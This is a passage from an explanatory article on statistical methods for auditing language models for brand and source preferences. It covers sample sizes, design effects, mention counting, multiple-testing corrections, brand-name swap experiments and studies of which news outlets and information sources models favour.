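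The paper's history is also a reason for some caution. Its first version recommended fixed numbers of runs, but the analysis code had replaced the study data with synthetic data, and Żatuchin has since withdrawn those recommendations. He also runs Rankfor.AI, a company that sells a product based on the method. Using a pilot to predict reliability has better support. In three datasets from other teams, the predictions were accurate to within 0.05 in 37 of 39 cases, although those datasets contained political questionnaires and benchmark scores, not brands.

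### Detecting a rise from 10% to 15%

Suppose brand A appears in 10% of answers to beginners' questions about running shoes, and an auditor wants to be able to detect a rate of 15% among experienced runners. The number of independent answers needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 gives the test at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists. The 0.84 gives it 80% power, so it detects a real difference of this size four times out of five. With rates of 0.10 and 0.15, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or 682, and slightly more careful versions give about 690.

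This assumes that every answer comes from a different prompt. Answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another, and the within-prompt correlation ρ measures how much. If every prompt has a 10% chance of producing brand A, ρ is 0. If one prompt in ten always produces A and the others never do, the mention rate is again 10% but ρ is 1, and repeating a prompt adds nothing. The survey statistician Leslie Kish's formula, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models, gives the factor by which repetition raises the number of answers needed. For *m* answers per prompt, this design effect is

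DEFF = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

With ten answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the auditor needs about 3,800 answers per group instead of 690. Other numbers of repeats give:

| Answers per prompt | Prompts per group | Answers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 690 | 690 |
| 2 | 518 | 1,035 |
| 5 | 414 | 2,070 |
| 10 | 380 | about 3,800 |
| 40 | 354 | about 14,150 |

Repeating prompts reduces the number the auditor has to write, but never below 345. However often the auditor repeats a prompt, its answers carry no more information than 1/ρ independent answers, which here is two. At half a cent per answer, the average that Żatuchin assumes, two groups of 3,800 answers cost $38, so price is not much of an obstacle.

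The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and published values vary widely. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Gemini models, measured a correlation of 0.171 across 8,830 answers to 350 prompts. Even that gave a design effect of 5.15, because each prompt had about 25 answers. The 8,830 answers therefore held only as much information as about 1,716 independent ones, and the published margins of error should have been about 2.3 times as wide.

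For a fixed total of *T* answers, the variance of the average is (*mV*_b + *V*_w)/*T*, which is smallest when each prompt is asked only once (*m* = 1). *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a different measurement, assuming that new prompts require no extra resources. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested the idea on multiple-choice questions. With the same number of calls, asking each prompt three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a pilot-based design that added new questions first and new wordings once the questions ran out.

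Repeats are still useful when the auditor cares about particular prompts. *New Report*, from the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. If a shop's website suggests one prompt to every visitor, the auditor should repeat that prompt many times. Repeats also help when the auditor compares two versions of a model on the same prompts. Much of the variation between prompts then cancels out, so the auditor may need far fewer answers than the table suggests.

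### Behaviour that hardly ever appears

Some preferences show up so rarely that an audit may miss them. If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of answers, the chance that *n* independent answers all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a rate of 1% and 300 answers, this is 4.9%. An auditor who finds nothing in 300 answers can say with about 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, though it could be only slightly below. In general, if none of *n* answers shows the behaviour, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. An auditor needs about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand answers, and with 300 would miss it about three times out of four.

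Repeating prompts weakens the evidence here too. If one prompt in a hundred always triggers the behaviour and the others never do, a test of 300 different prompts would miss it 5% of the time, but a test of 30 prompts repeated ten times each would miss it 74% of the time.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change an auditor's mind. Finding no instances of a behaviour in 520 answers is 0.77 times as likely if the true rate is one in 1,000 as if it is one in 2,000, so the result barely helps to tell the two rates apart. A well-chosen test can be far more efficient. If it brings out the behaviour 90% of the time in models that have a preference and 10% of the time in models that don't, a single clean run favours the absence of the preference by nine to one. An auditor would need about 4,400 clean answers to ordinary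 prompts to get equally strong evidence for the lower of the two rare rates.

Rare behaviour can still affect many people. If a billion users each ask for one recommendation a week, a rate of one in 1,000 means a million affected answers a week. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict behaviour across more queries than they test. They estimate each query's probability of producing the behaviour and track how the highest of these probabilities grows as they add queries. Their forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. They studied dangerous behaviour, such as helping with chemical synthesis, so the method remains to be tried on commercial preferences.

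### Turning answers into counts

A program that counts mentions by searching for names can make errors larger than the preference under study. In Żatuchin's set of 3,750 answers, the first program searched for brand names as strings of letters and found the accounting firm EY in 2,912 answers, because it matched the "ey" in words like "they" and "money". After he required whole words and checked capitals and context, the count fell to 437. In a smaller set, 100 of 117 apparent mentions in two models' answers were "away" and "ember", which are brand names but also ordinary English words.

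A fixed reply format avoids much of this. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) had models end with a line giving only the letter of the chosen product, and Malthouse and colleagues asked for a plain list of names. But Parikh found that the format itself may change the recommendation. The auditor also has to merge different names for the same brand. Malthouse's team wrote a dictionary for each product category that covered spellings, abbreviations, parent companies and product lines, and counted each brand only once per list. For web sources, *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (2026) warns that a redirecting link can hide the publisher, that language versions can split one site into several, and that a domain containing a brand's name may not belong to that brand.

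Language models can read free text more flexibly, but they disagree with each other. Jack and colleagues counted a recommendation only if Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini both found it. The two models' lists had a similarity of only 0.65 to 0.67, so this rule probably left out some genuine recommendations. Having one model reread the text is a weaker safeguard than adding a second model. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, ten repeated judgements of an item were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. In Rienecker and colleagues' ChoiceEval, GPT-4o read each answer five times, which may therefore have caught occasional slips but not a misreading that it repeated every time.

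The auditor should therefore read a random sample of answers by hand, including some in which the program found no mention. If the true mention rate is 10%, and the program misses one mention in ten and wrongly reports the brand in 5% of the other answers, the measured rate will be 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 13.5%. If the program makes these errors in only one of two groups that both have a true rate of 10%, the auditor will see a false difference of 3.5 percentage points, which is most of the difference between 10% and 15%. Even if the auditor finds no false mentions in 200 hand-checked answers, the program's false-mention rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

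A brand's rate depends on whether refusals and empty replies are counted. In Żatuchin's data, 136 of GPT-5.2's 1,250 answers were empty, and he treated them as missing. If a brand appeared in 557 of the other 1,114, its rate would be 50% without the empty answers and 44.6% with them. The first rate is how often the model names the brand when it answers, and the second is how often users see the brand, so it is best to report both. Models also differ in how many brands they list, so Monaco and colleagues divided each rate by the average for the same sector and search assistant.

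When the auditor supplies the options, their order affects which one the model picks. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) found that models, taken together, picked the hotel in fifth place 3.7 percentage points less often than the one in first. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a first-place advantage of about 26 points. If brand A always came first, an auditor testing that model could mistake this advantage for a strong preference for brand A. *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025) shuffles the options repeatedly and measures how closely the resulting rankings agree. Rankings also vary by chance, so the auditor should compare that agreement with the agreement among repeated runs in an unchanged order.

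### Margins of error and many brands

The calculation of a margin of error has to respect the way the auditor collected the answers. One method is to resample whole prompts, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does:

1. Draw prompts at random from the audit, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original set.
2. Keep all the answers to each prompt together, and calculate the mention rate.
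3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If the set includes several wordings of the same question, the auditor should resample whole questions, keeping all the wordings of each one together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula that produces much the same result without resampling, by adding the correlations within each group of wordings to the usual standard error.

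If the 240 lists behind Craftsman's 35.4% were independent, the margin of error would be about 6 points either way. But they came from 20 prompts with 12 lists each, and a correlation of 0.5 between lists from the same prompt would widen it to about 15 points. Methods that account for this grouping still produce margins that are too narrow when there are few groups, and *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum. Jack and colleagues resampled groups drawn from only about 20 requests, so their margins are probably too narrow. But their upper limit for reworded prompts was 0.361, well below the 0.50 for unchanged ones.

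Testing many brands creates another problem. If an auditor tests 50 brands at the 5% level and none has really changed, they should expect two or three false alarms. With independent tests, the chance of at least one is 92%. There are two common corrections:

- Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/50, the next with 0.05/49, and so on, and stops at the first that fails. It keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%.
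- The Benjamini–Hochberg method looks for the last p-value in the ordered list that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/50, and accepts everything up to that point. It aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the findings below 5%.

Suppose the four smallest p-values from 50 tests are 0.0004, 0.0015, 0.0028 and 0.012, and the rest are much larger. Holm's method flags only one brand, while Benjamini–Hochberg flags three. Holm's is the better choice before accusing a company of favouritism, and Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first search for brands that deserve a closer look. With a stricter p-value threshold of 0.001 for each test, detecting the rise from 10% to 15% takes about 1,490 independent answers per group instead of 690.

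The correction has to cover every comparison the auditor made, including those with other models, wordings and ways of counting. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends listing these comparisons before collecting any data. An auditor who notices a surprising brand during the audit can still test it properly with new prompts.

### Signs of a false finding

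A striking result deserves suspicion if it has any of these features:

- It depends on one or two prompts and disappears when the auditor leaves them out.
- The brand's name is short or an ordinary word, and nobody has read the answers that supposedly mention it.
- The tilt appears only when the brand comes first among the options, or only when refusals count as zeros.
- The two groups of answers date from different weeks. A service can change without announcing a new version, so it is safer to alternate between the groups during collection.
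- The brand stood out among dozens, and the auditor never tested it on fresh prompts.

The auditor can also run the whole analysis on a comparison where there is nothing to find. Żatuchin did this with politically neutral questions that another team had repeatedly asked ChatGPT. One of his tests for changes over time flagged a change in 142 of 180 cases, while another flagged none in the same answers. He traced the flagged changes to a fault in the first test and recommended replacing it.

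The equivalent check for a brand audit is to split one model's answers into two halves at random by prompt and test whether brand A's mention rate differs between them. Over many such splits, about 5% should show a significant difference at the 5% level. With ten repeats per prompt and a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same prompt, a test that treats every answer as independent would show a significant difference in about 40% of splits.

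## Swapping brand names to separate preference from merit

A mention rate can't distinguish a preference for brand A's name from a judgement that A makes better shoes, because the name always refers to A's own products.

A swap experiment separates the two by putting a different name on the same text. Let R(*t*, *n*) be the average place in which a model ranks a product page with text *t* and name *n*, where 1 is best. The gap between two real competitors then has two parts:

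R(*t*_B, B) − R(*t*_A, A) = [R(*t*_A, B) − R(*t*_A, A)] + [R(*t*_B, B) − R(*t*_A, B)].

The first bracket is the effect of the name, since both of its terms use A's text. The second is the effect of the text, since both of its terms use B's name. No real page has A's text and B's name, so the auditor has to make one. Researchers who study hiring discrimination do the same by sending out identical résumés under different names.

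### How to run a swap

1. Choose a question, such as which running shoes to buy, and collect several competing product pages.
2. On one page, replace every name with a placeholder, including product names, technologies and the web address. Then fill the placeholders with different sets of names.
3. Show the model the pages in many orders, so that each page appears in each position equally often.
4. Ask for a complete ranking each time, and compare the page's average place under each name.

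Swap experiments must balance the order of pages because a page's position in the prompt can also affect its rank. In a swap experiment by Monaco and colleagues, the same page ranked 3.27 on average when it came first in the prompt and 3.54 when it came last. That difference is more than half the size of the brand-name effect in the same experiment.

An easier method keeps the real brand names and adjusts for product differences statistically, but it can mistake an omitted difference for a preference. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between real New York hotels and estimated how much each hotel chain's name affected their choices after adjusting for price, stars, reviews and several other features. Of the 23 models that did more than pick by position, 11 preferred all five chains to comparable independent hotels. When he also adjusted for neighbourhood, the number fell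 to 7. GPT-5.4's odds of choosing a Wyndham hotel over a comparable independent one dropped from about 9:1 to about 3.4:1. Part of the apparent preference for chains was therefore a preference for their locations, and other omitted features might explain more of it.

### The field audit

Monaco's team ran both a count and a swap on the same market. For the count, the researchers took commercial terms that Italians search for on Google and that name no brand. A language model turned each term into a question, such as which motorbike insurance to choose, giving 20 questions in each of four sectors: insurance, travel, fashion and beauty, and sport. The researchers asked three assistants (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar) each question on its own and after each of three short descriptions of a buyer. They ran every combination ten times with web search off and ten times with it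 on, for a total of 19,200 answers.

A brand entered the analysis if at least one assistant mentioned it five times or more in its sector, which left 1,176 brands. The researchers measured a brand's popularity by *v*, the number of Google searches for its name in Italy in an average month, and fitted a straight line:

mention rate = *a* + *b* log₁₀(1 + *v*).

The slope *b* is the number of extra answers per hundred that mention a brand when people search for it ten times as often.

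In 23 of the 24 combinations of assistant, sector and search setting, a brand's popularity had a significant positive correlation with how often the assistant mentioned it. The exception was Perplexity on travel with search off. With search on, the assistants mentioned and cited brands in the most popular fifth 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand in the same sector. The evidence for citations was weaker, with a significant correlation in only 8 of 12 combinations.

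On average, a brand in the most popular fifth appeared in 1.2% to 5.3% of answers, depending on the assistant. These rates are low partly because each covers all 20 questions in a sector, and a company that makes only padel rackets is unlikely to appear in answers about treadmills. Adidas, by contrast, came up in answers about both padel rackets and trekking shoes. Some of the advantage of popular brands may therefore come from selling a wider range of products, rather than from favouritism or quality.

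Describing the buyer reduced the advantage somewhat. Across all sectors, the slope was 0.98 for questions without a description and 0.80 for those with a thrifty buyer, such as, in sport, a parent who had just taken up exercise and wanted to spend as little as possible. This is probably because the model tends to name the best-known brands when a question is vague, whereas a budget gives it a specific need to match.

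### Web search off and on

Monaco's team expected web search to weaken the link between popularity and mentions, but the slope was almost the same with search on:

| Assistant | Slope, search off | Slope, search on | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.94 | 0.86 | −0.07 (−0.19 to 0.03) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1.34 | 1.37 | +0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |
| Perplexity Sonar | 0.34 | 0.43 | +0.10 (0.00 to 0.20) |
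| All three | 0.87 | 0.89 | +0.02 (−0.03 to 0.07) |

(The differences come from unrounded slopes.)

These averages combine some changes in opposite directions. For insurance, search raised GPT's slope from 0.71 to 1.52 and Perplexity's from 0.06 to 0.97. Perplexity's slope was so low without search because it almost never named an insurer. For sport, search lowered Perplexity's slope from 0.79 to 0.45. Gemini's result is hard to interpret because it searched in fewer than half the cases where it could. When it did search, its slope was only 0.95, but Gemini chose when to search, so those questions may have differed from the rest.

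Search may preserve popular brands' lead partly because models include familiar brands in their search queries. In travel, 45% of the mentioned brands in the most popular fifth appeared in GPT's first search query, compared with 7% in the least popular fifth. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, found a similar pattern for American home internet providers. GPT-5.4 nano included a brand in its searches 67% of the time if it also recommended that brand from memory, and 11% otherwise.

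The pages GPT's search returns matter too. When Monaco's team compared pairs of GPT's answers to the same question, pairs with more similar search queries mentioned more similar brands, which would be surprising if the brands came from memory alone. In 95.5% of cases, the name of a brand GPT mentioned appeared in at least one page its search returned. That doesn't prove the page caused the mention, since GPT might have named the brand anyway.

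### One page under five names

For the controlled study, the researchers took 24 of the 80 questions, six per sector, and gave the models five real product pages for each. They changed only one page, the target. This was the page that had ranked closest to the middle in a trial run, so it had room to move both up and down. For running shoes, the target was a page from ASICS. The last column below gives the average gain over all 24 questions:

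| Brand on the page | Product name | Brand in the running-shoe question | Places gained over the invented brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Real | ASICS | 0.44 |
| Original | Invented | ASICS | 0.30 |
| Better known | Invented | Nike | 0.24 |
| Less known | Invented | Mizuno | 0.19 |
| Invented | Invented | Kervino | 0 |

Each version came in four wordings, the original and three rewrites by GPT-5.5. One rewrite put the decisive facts first and added headings and lists, another made the prose more fluent, and the third made it sound more authoritative. A different model checked that the facts stayed the same. The three assistants from the field audit, with search off, and DeepSeek-V3.2 then ranked the pages. Each model received the pages in ten balanced orders, twice per order, for a total of 38,400 rankings (24 questions × 5 sets of names × 4 wordings × 20 runs × 4 models).

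The target page ranked 3.21 on average under its real names and 3.65 under invented ones, so it placed 0.44 places higher with the real names. Resampling whole questions gives a 95% interval of 0.23 to 0.69 for this difference. The average rank doesn't show how often the page came first, which is what would matter if an agent bought only the top item.

All four models favoured the real names, by between 0.24 places (DeepSeek) and 0.57 (GPT). The effect was largest in fashion and beauty, at 0.68, and smallest in sport, at 0.26. With the original wording, three pages, from Montblanc, Allianz Direct and the tour operator Veratour, each gained more than 1.3 places. The average stayed between 0.39 and 0.49 whichever question the researchers left out, so it does not depend on any one of these pages.

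Thorough rewrites of a page's style gained only 0.02 places, and the interval rules out a gain of more than 0.05. Companies now pay for this kind of rewriting under the name "generative engine optimisation". The result also helps to validate the experiment, because the effect of a new name would have been hard to interpret if any change to a page had shifted its rank. The rewrites could not add facts, so copy that makes new claims might work better.

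### Why popularity mattered only in the field audit

In the controlled study, using a better-known real brand name made no significant difference to the target's ranking. The target ranked 0.05 places higher under the better-known name than under the less-known one, even though Italians searched for the better-known brand about 240 times as often on average. Based on the slope in the field audit, a gap of that size corresponds to about two more mentions per hundred answers, which is a lot because most brands appear in fewer than one answer per hundred.

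The main reason is probably that the two studies used different tasks. In the field audit, a model had to recall a brand or find one by searching, which favors famous names. In the controlled study, the model only had to rank five pages it was given, so it could not pass over Mizuno by failing to recall the name. Parikh found a similar difference between naming a brand and picking one.

In practice, a popular brand may have better products, a wider range and more coverage on the web. The controlled study also held these constant when it replaced Mizuno's name with Nike's on the ASICS page.

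Both brands were also familiar to the models, since the less-known one had to have appeared in answers during the field audit. The large drop came with a name that could not have been in any model's training data. Familiarity may therefore work more like a threshold than a scale, with models rating Mizuno and Nike about the same but Kervino lower. That would put new companies at a disadvantage but be fairly good for small established ones.

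The study can't rule out a modest effect of popularity, because the interval around the better-known brand's 0.05 lead over the less-known brand runs from −0.11 to 0.22. The upper end is half the advantage of real names over invented ones. In the 14 questions where the models rated the better-known brand as more widely known than the target's own brand, the lead was 0.15, but this was still not significant.

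Swapping brand names among supplied pages can't rule out that a model favours popular brands. The model could rank Nike and Mizuno equally in every swap and still leave Mizuno out of most of its answers. The field audit would show the omission, but not whether the quality of Mizuno's shoes justified it.

### Identical products, one familiar name

In Monaco's experiment, real differences between the five pages could also affect the model's choice. Chu and Hou removed those differences in *Incumbent Advantage*. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products with the same price, ingredients, rating and number of reviews. One product had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. If names didn't matter, the models would pick the real brand about 10% of the time. They picked it in all 670 valid trials, in English and in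 Chinese.

That result shows a very consistent preference but not necessarily a strong one. Suppose that a model gives a familiar name a small bonus *δ*, and each unit of extra quality adds *β* to a product's score. In a contest between two products, a simple model of the probability that an unknown brand with a quality advantage *d* will win is

P(unknown brand wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(*δ* − *βd*)).

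When the products are identical, *d* is zero and they differ only in name. The favored brand will then win nearly every time, even if its bonus is small, provided that the bonus is large compared with the randomness in the model's choices. To measure the bonus, an auditor has to give the unknown brand a quality advantage and increase it until the two brands win equally often. This happens at *d* = *δ*/*β*, the quality advantage that exactly offsets the name.

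Chu and Hou did this in 9,220 valid head-to-head trials. When the products were identical, the invented brand won between 3.6% and 6.0% of the time. When it had the smallest advantage they tested in rating, price, number of reviews or ingredients, it won between 64% and 80% of the time. They estimate that a rating advantage of 0.075 stars would make the contest even, but they did not test that value. They interpolated it linearly from the results at 0 and 0.1 stars.

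The average also hides a large difference between models. When the invented brand's rating was a tenth of a star higher, it won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude. Larger rating advantages raised Claude's figure to no more than 42.5%, so a better rating alone did not end the known brand's dominance there.

A large overall difference in quality mattered much more. When the invented brand had clearly better specifications than the real one, the models chose the real brand in only 3% of trials. In another test with 14,395 valid trials, the specifications accounted for 82.4% of the variation in rank and the brand for just 1.2%. Such percentages depend on how widely the researchers vary each factor, and here they varied quality from low to high. At medium quality, the real brand had an average rank of 1.5 out of ten and the invented ones 5.6, so the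 name could still matter a great deal among ordinary products.

The same pattern appeared with USB cables and batteries, where buyers can compare quality more easily. When specifications were equal, Anker cables and Duracell batteries won every list of ten. An invented brand rated a tenth of a star higher beat Anker 43.4% of the time and Duracell 67.3%.

Chu and Hou argue that these results reflect a preference for known brands rather than a penalty for unfamiliar names. They reason that a general distrust of unknown names would take a large advantage to overcome and would be equally strong whether the competing brand was Anker or Duracell. Neither point is decisive, because the distrust could be mild, and cables and batteries differ in more than their leading brands. Their contests also all compare a real brand with invented ones, so they can't show how a famous brand would fare against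 an obscure real one. In Monaco's results, two real brands of very different popularity ranked about the same and both beat the invented one, which fits a penalty for unfamiliar names rather well.

### Recognising a brand from its text

Replacing the names on a page may not hide which brand it belongs to. Monaco's team showed the models the target pages with every name replaced and asked them to identify the brand. The models were right 38% of the time. They always recognised two pages from the skincare brand The Ordinary, and never recognised the pages in four other questions. The ASICS page was among the more recognisable, with the models identifying it 67% of the time.

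Recognition could distort the result of a swap in either direction. A model that recognises ASICS under the name Kervino might still rate the page higher because it is from ASICS, which would understate the brand's advantage. Or it might rate the page lower because it seems to be a copy, which would overstate the advantage.

The 38% is an upper limit, because the test invited the models to guess and the ranking task did not. When the page carried another name, no answer in the ranking task mentioned the original brand. The effect of the real names was not clearly larger or smaller on pages that the models recognised more often. But the correlation of 0.10 comes from only 24 questions, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.5. Recognition did seem to matter for the product's name. Using the real product name instead of an invented one improved the ranking by 0.24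 places on the more recognisable pages and by only 0.03 on the others.

Chen and Koudas provide a better answer to the objection. They gave models short profiles of five products and either masked or revealed the brand names, leaving every other fact unchanged. The models could identify some large internet providers from the masked profiles, but they never identified the small software vendors. Recognition therefore can't explain why one of those vendors, Loopio, reached GPT-5.4 nano's top three 16 percentage points more often when its name was visible.

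### Names that do not fit the page

Swapping brand names can produce implausible pages. A description of an ASICS shoe that carries Nike's name, with a product name Nike has never used, may look like an error or a fake. The model could then rank the page lower because of the mismatch, regardless of any preference for or against Nike.

Comparing Nike with Mizuno largely avoids this problem, because both names are out of place on another company's page. Monaco's team also estimated the effect of the mismatch by comparing these two brands with the original, using the same invented product for all three. The page ranked 0.08 places lower on average under the wrong brands, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.20.

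For 15 of the 24 questions, the researchers could also use a real product of the substitute brand. For example, they put the names of Nike's Pegasus 41 and Mizuno's Wave Rider 29 on the ASICS page. In these 9,600 additional rankings, the target ranked 0.27 places higher under the better-known name than under the invented brand, and 0.29 places higher under the less-known name. Odd product names therefore explain neither the penalty for invented brands nor the lack of a difference between the two real ones. But a real product name can also create a mismatch if the features on the page differ from what the model learned about the Pegasus in training.

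Real companies founded after a model's training would make a better comparison than invented ones, because their names would be unfamiliar to the model but real. Monaco and his co-authors suggest this as a next step.

### What a name can say about quality

The most serious objection is that a brand name may carry relevant information. A page rarely covers how a company handles returns or whether its shoes wear out early, and a known brand has a record that an unknown one lacks. A careful shopper choosing between two moisturisers with identical specifications might reasonably pick CeraVe every time, because even slight evidence is enough to break a tie. The 670 wins out of 670 are therefore compatible with good advice.

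A name can also lower a product's ranking. In Chen and Koudas's experiment, revealing the name of Spectrum, an American cable company, lowered its chance of reaching GPT-5.4 nano's top three by 33 percentage points. Many of the questions were about fibre internet, and the model may have been using information it had learned about the company.

To test this explanation, the researchers told the models that the names had been assigned at random and carried no information. The same profile still reached GPT-5.4 nano's top three 80% of the time under one name and 39% under another. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the spread was 18 points. A model that followed the instruction would have ignored the names, so differences this large are hard to defend as inferences about quality. But both models are small, and larger ones might follow the instruction better.

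An auditor can also add the missing information to each page. Song, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *Source Preference in the Wild* that this weakened agents' preferences for particular websites, which suggests that agents partly use a familiar name to fill gaps in the description. If a brand's advantage disappears once every page states the product's warranty, return rate and complaints, the model was probably using the name as a substitute for those facts. If the advantage remains, the case for favouritism is stronger, although the model could still be inferring something from the name that the auditor left out. Kireyev similarly concludes from his hotel study that choices alone can't show whether a model prefers a chain or has absorbed associations with its name.

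## Testing for preferences between sources of information

Swap experiments also work for sources of information, such as newspapers. A source's name, like a brand's, can be evidence of quality. It is sensible to trust a statistics office over an anonymous post about last year's inflation. An auditor has to distinguish this kind of judgment from favouritism.

The basic test needs two source names, A and B, and two texts that report the same thing in different words. The auditor labels one text A and the other B, then swaps the labels, and shows each version in both orders, which makes four prompts. A model that always picks the text that comes first, or always picks the better-written one, will choose the text labeled A in two of the four. Only a preference for the label moves A's share away from half. In another version, the two texts contradict each other and the auditor asks the model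 for the disputed fact, which shows which source's information the model uses in its answer.

### Stated rankings and actual choices

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025 for preferences among news outlets, research venues and online shops. In the direct test, a model saw two names and ranked them, for instance by journalistic standards. In the indirect test, it saw two news stories with the same content, each under an outlet's name, and chose which to publish.

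The researchers calculated the share of comparisons each source won. The table shows the standard deviation of these shares in percentage points. The standard deviation is zero if all sources win equally often, and its highest possible value is about 29, when a model ranks the sources in a perfectly consistent order.

| Model | News outlets, direct | News outlets, indirect | Online shops, direct | Online shops, indirect |
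|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 29.0 | 18.1 | 27.9 | 18.3 |
| Phi-4 | 29.2 | 19.6 | 28.1 | 20.2 |
| Ministral-8B | 28.5 | 16.9 | 28.8 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.7 | 10.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

When asked directly, most models ranked news outlets almost perfectly consistently. Their preferences were usually weaker when they were given text to read. Ministral-8B ranked shops consistently, but the shop's name made almost no difference when the model chose between two listings for the same product. Llama's measured preference between shops was zero, but this result is ambiguous because a model that always picks the first listing would also choose each shop in exactly half of its comparisons.

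The direct rankings did not reliably predict the indirect ones, and agreement between them varied widely by model and type of source. GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favour news accounts with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to high follower counts when it chose between articles. Asking a model which newspapers it trusts is therefore an easy way to find candidates for an audit, but it can't replace testing what the model selects.

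Some preferences depended sensibly on the subject. Models chose a paper labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if it was about health, and 19% of the time if it was about computer vision. Other preferences depended on how the label was written. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given the name, but in only 53% when given the handle @apfactcheck. An auditor should use the form of the name that the deployed system would show to the model.

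### Real news with hidden and swapped labels

Khan and colleagues then moved to real articles from AllSides, a website that presents left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same event. For each of 3,855 events, a model read three articles and picked the one it would publish. The researchers repeated this under six conditions:

- The model saw the titles and texts but no sources.
- It saw the true sources as well.
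- It saw the true sources, with an instruction to disregard its preconceptions about them.
- In three further conditions, two of the three sources exchanged labels, so that a right-leaning outlet's article might carry a left-leaning outlet's name.

When the sources are hidden, differences in how a model treats the articles come from their text. Adding true or swapped labels makes it possible to measure the effect of the source's name. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and much of this preference followed the label. They chose right-leaning articles more often when those articles carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Even with the sources hidden, the models tended not to choose right-leaning articles, and the true labels strengthened this tendency. An auditor who had tested only the true labels could have mistaken a preference for certain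 outlets for a preference for certain political views.

The direct rankings did predict the general direction here, since the models had also favored left-leaning and centrist outlets in the earlier tests. The smaller models from the same developers chose more evenly, which fits their weaker preferences in those tests.

Telling the model to ignore the source and "focus solely on the quality of the article" hardly reduced its preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets, and the preference sometimes rose. Other instructions worked better. In a separate test with Amazon sellers, telling GPT-4.1-Nano to prioritise price raised its choice of the cheapest offer from 48.4% to 70%. A model may be better at applying a criterion than at disregarding something it has already read, but the two tasks differ too much to be sure.

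The researchers also checked whether ten large collections of training text could explain the models' rankings. They counted how often each outlet's name appeared in the same document as the phrase "journalistic standards", but the counts didn't match the rankings. Fox News had a high count and a low ranking, while CNN and the BBC had lower counts and ranked well. This rules out frequency alone as an explanation, but the training text could still have shaped the rankings, because the counts don't distinguish praise from criticism.

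### Contradictory facts from invented sources

In a test that uses real news, a model's choice of source may be affected by the outlets' political reputations or by what the model already knows about the story. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) avoided both problems in *Whose Facts Win?* by inventing the facts and the sources. They started with 373 fictional entities, such as people, places and companies, and changed one detail at a time to produce 7,440 pairs of contradictory tables. For example, a table attributed to the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights might say that Sarah Kim was born on 15 October 1986, while one attributed to a social media user says 14 August 1987.

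Thirteen models with public weights then had to choose between the two dates, with the tables in both orders. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly, and defined a source preference as

SP = P(first date | sources shown) − P(first date | no sources shown).

If a model gives the 1986 date a probability of 55% without sources and 75% when the registry supports it against the social media user, SP is 20 percentage points in favour of the registry. Subtracting the 55% removes any preference for the date itself. The invented details also seem equally plausible, since the models chose the altered version between 48.7% and 53.6% of the time without sources.

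Eleven of the 13 models ranked both types of institution (government offices and newspapers) above both types of individual (named people and social media users). The combined ranking put government first and newspapers second, followed by people and social media users.

Every model's preferences were also strictly transitive, so a model that favoured government over newspapers and newspapers over people also favoured government over people. For a single model, this is weak evidence of a real ranking. Four source types make six pairs, and if a coin flip decided each pair, 24 of the 64 equally likely outcomes would be transitive. But the probability that thirteen independent models would all be transitive by chance is only about three in a million.

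Models also tended to prefer information from newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. To check whether any large number would have this effect, Schuster and colleagues relabelled the newspapers' circulation figures as article IDs, and the preference disappeared.

As in Khan's study, asking models directly about their preferences was an imperfect guide to their actual preferences. The researchers compared the two in 195 combinations of a model and a pair of source types. In 139, the stated preference was in the same direction as the actual one but significantly stronger. In 38, or about one in five, the stated preference significantly favoured the other source type.

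### Measuring agreement with Kendall's W

The 13 models' rankings were similar, with a Kendall's W of 0.74. This statistic measures how closely several rankings of the same items agree. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if every item's ranks add up to the same total.

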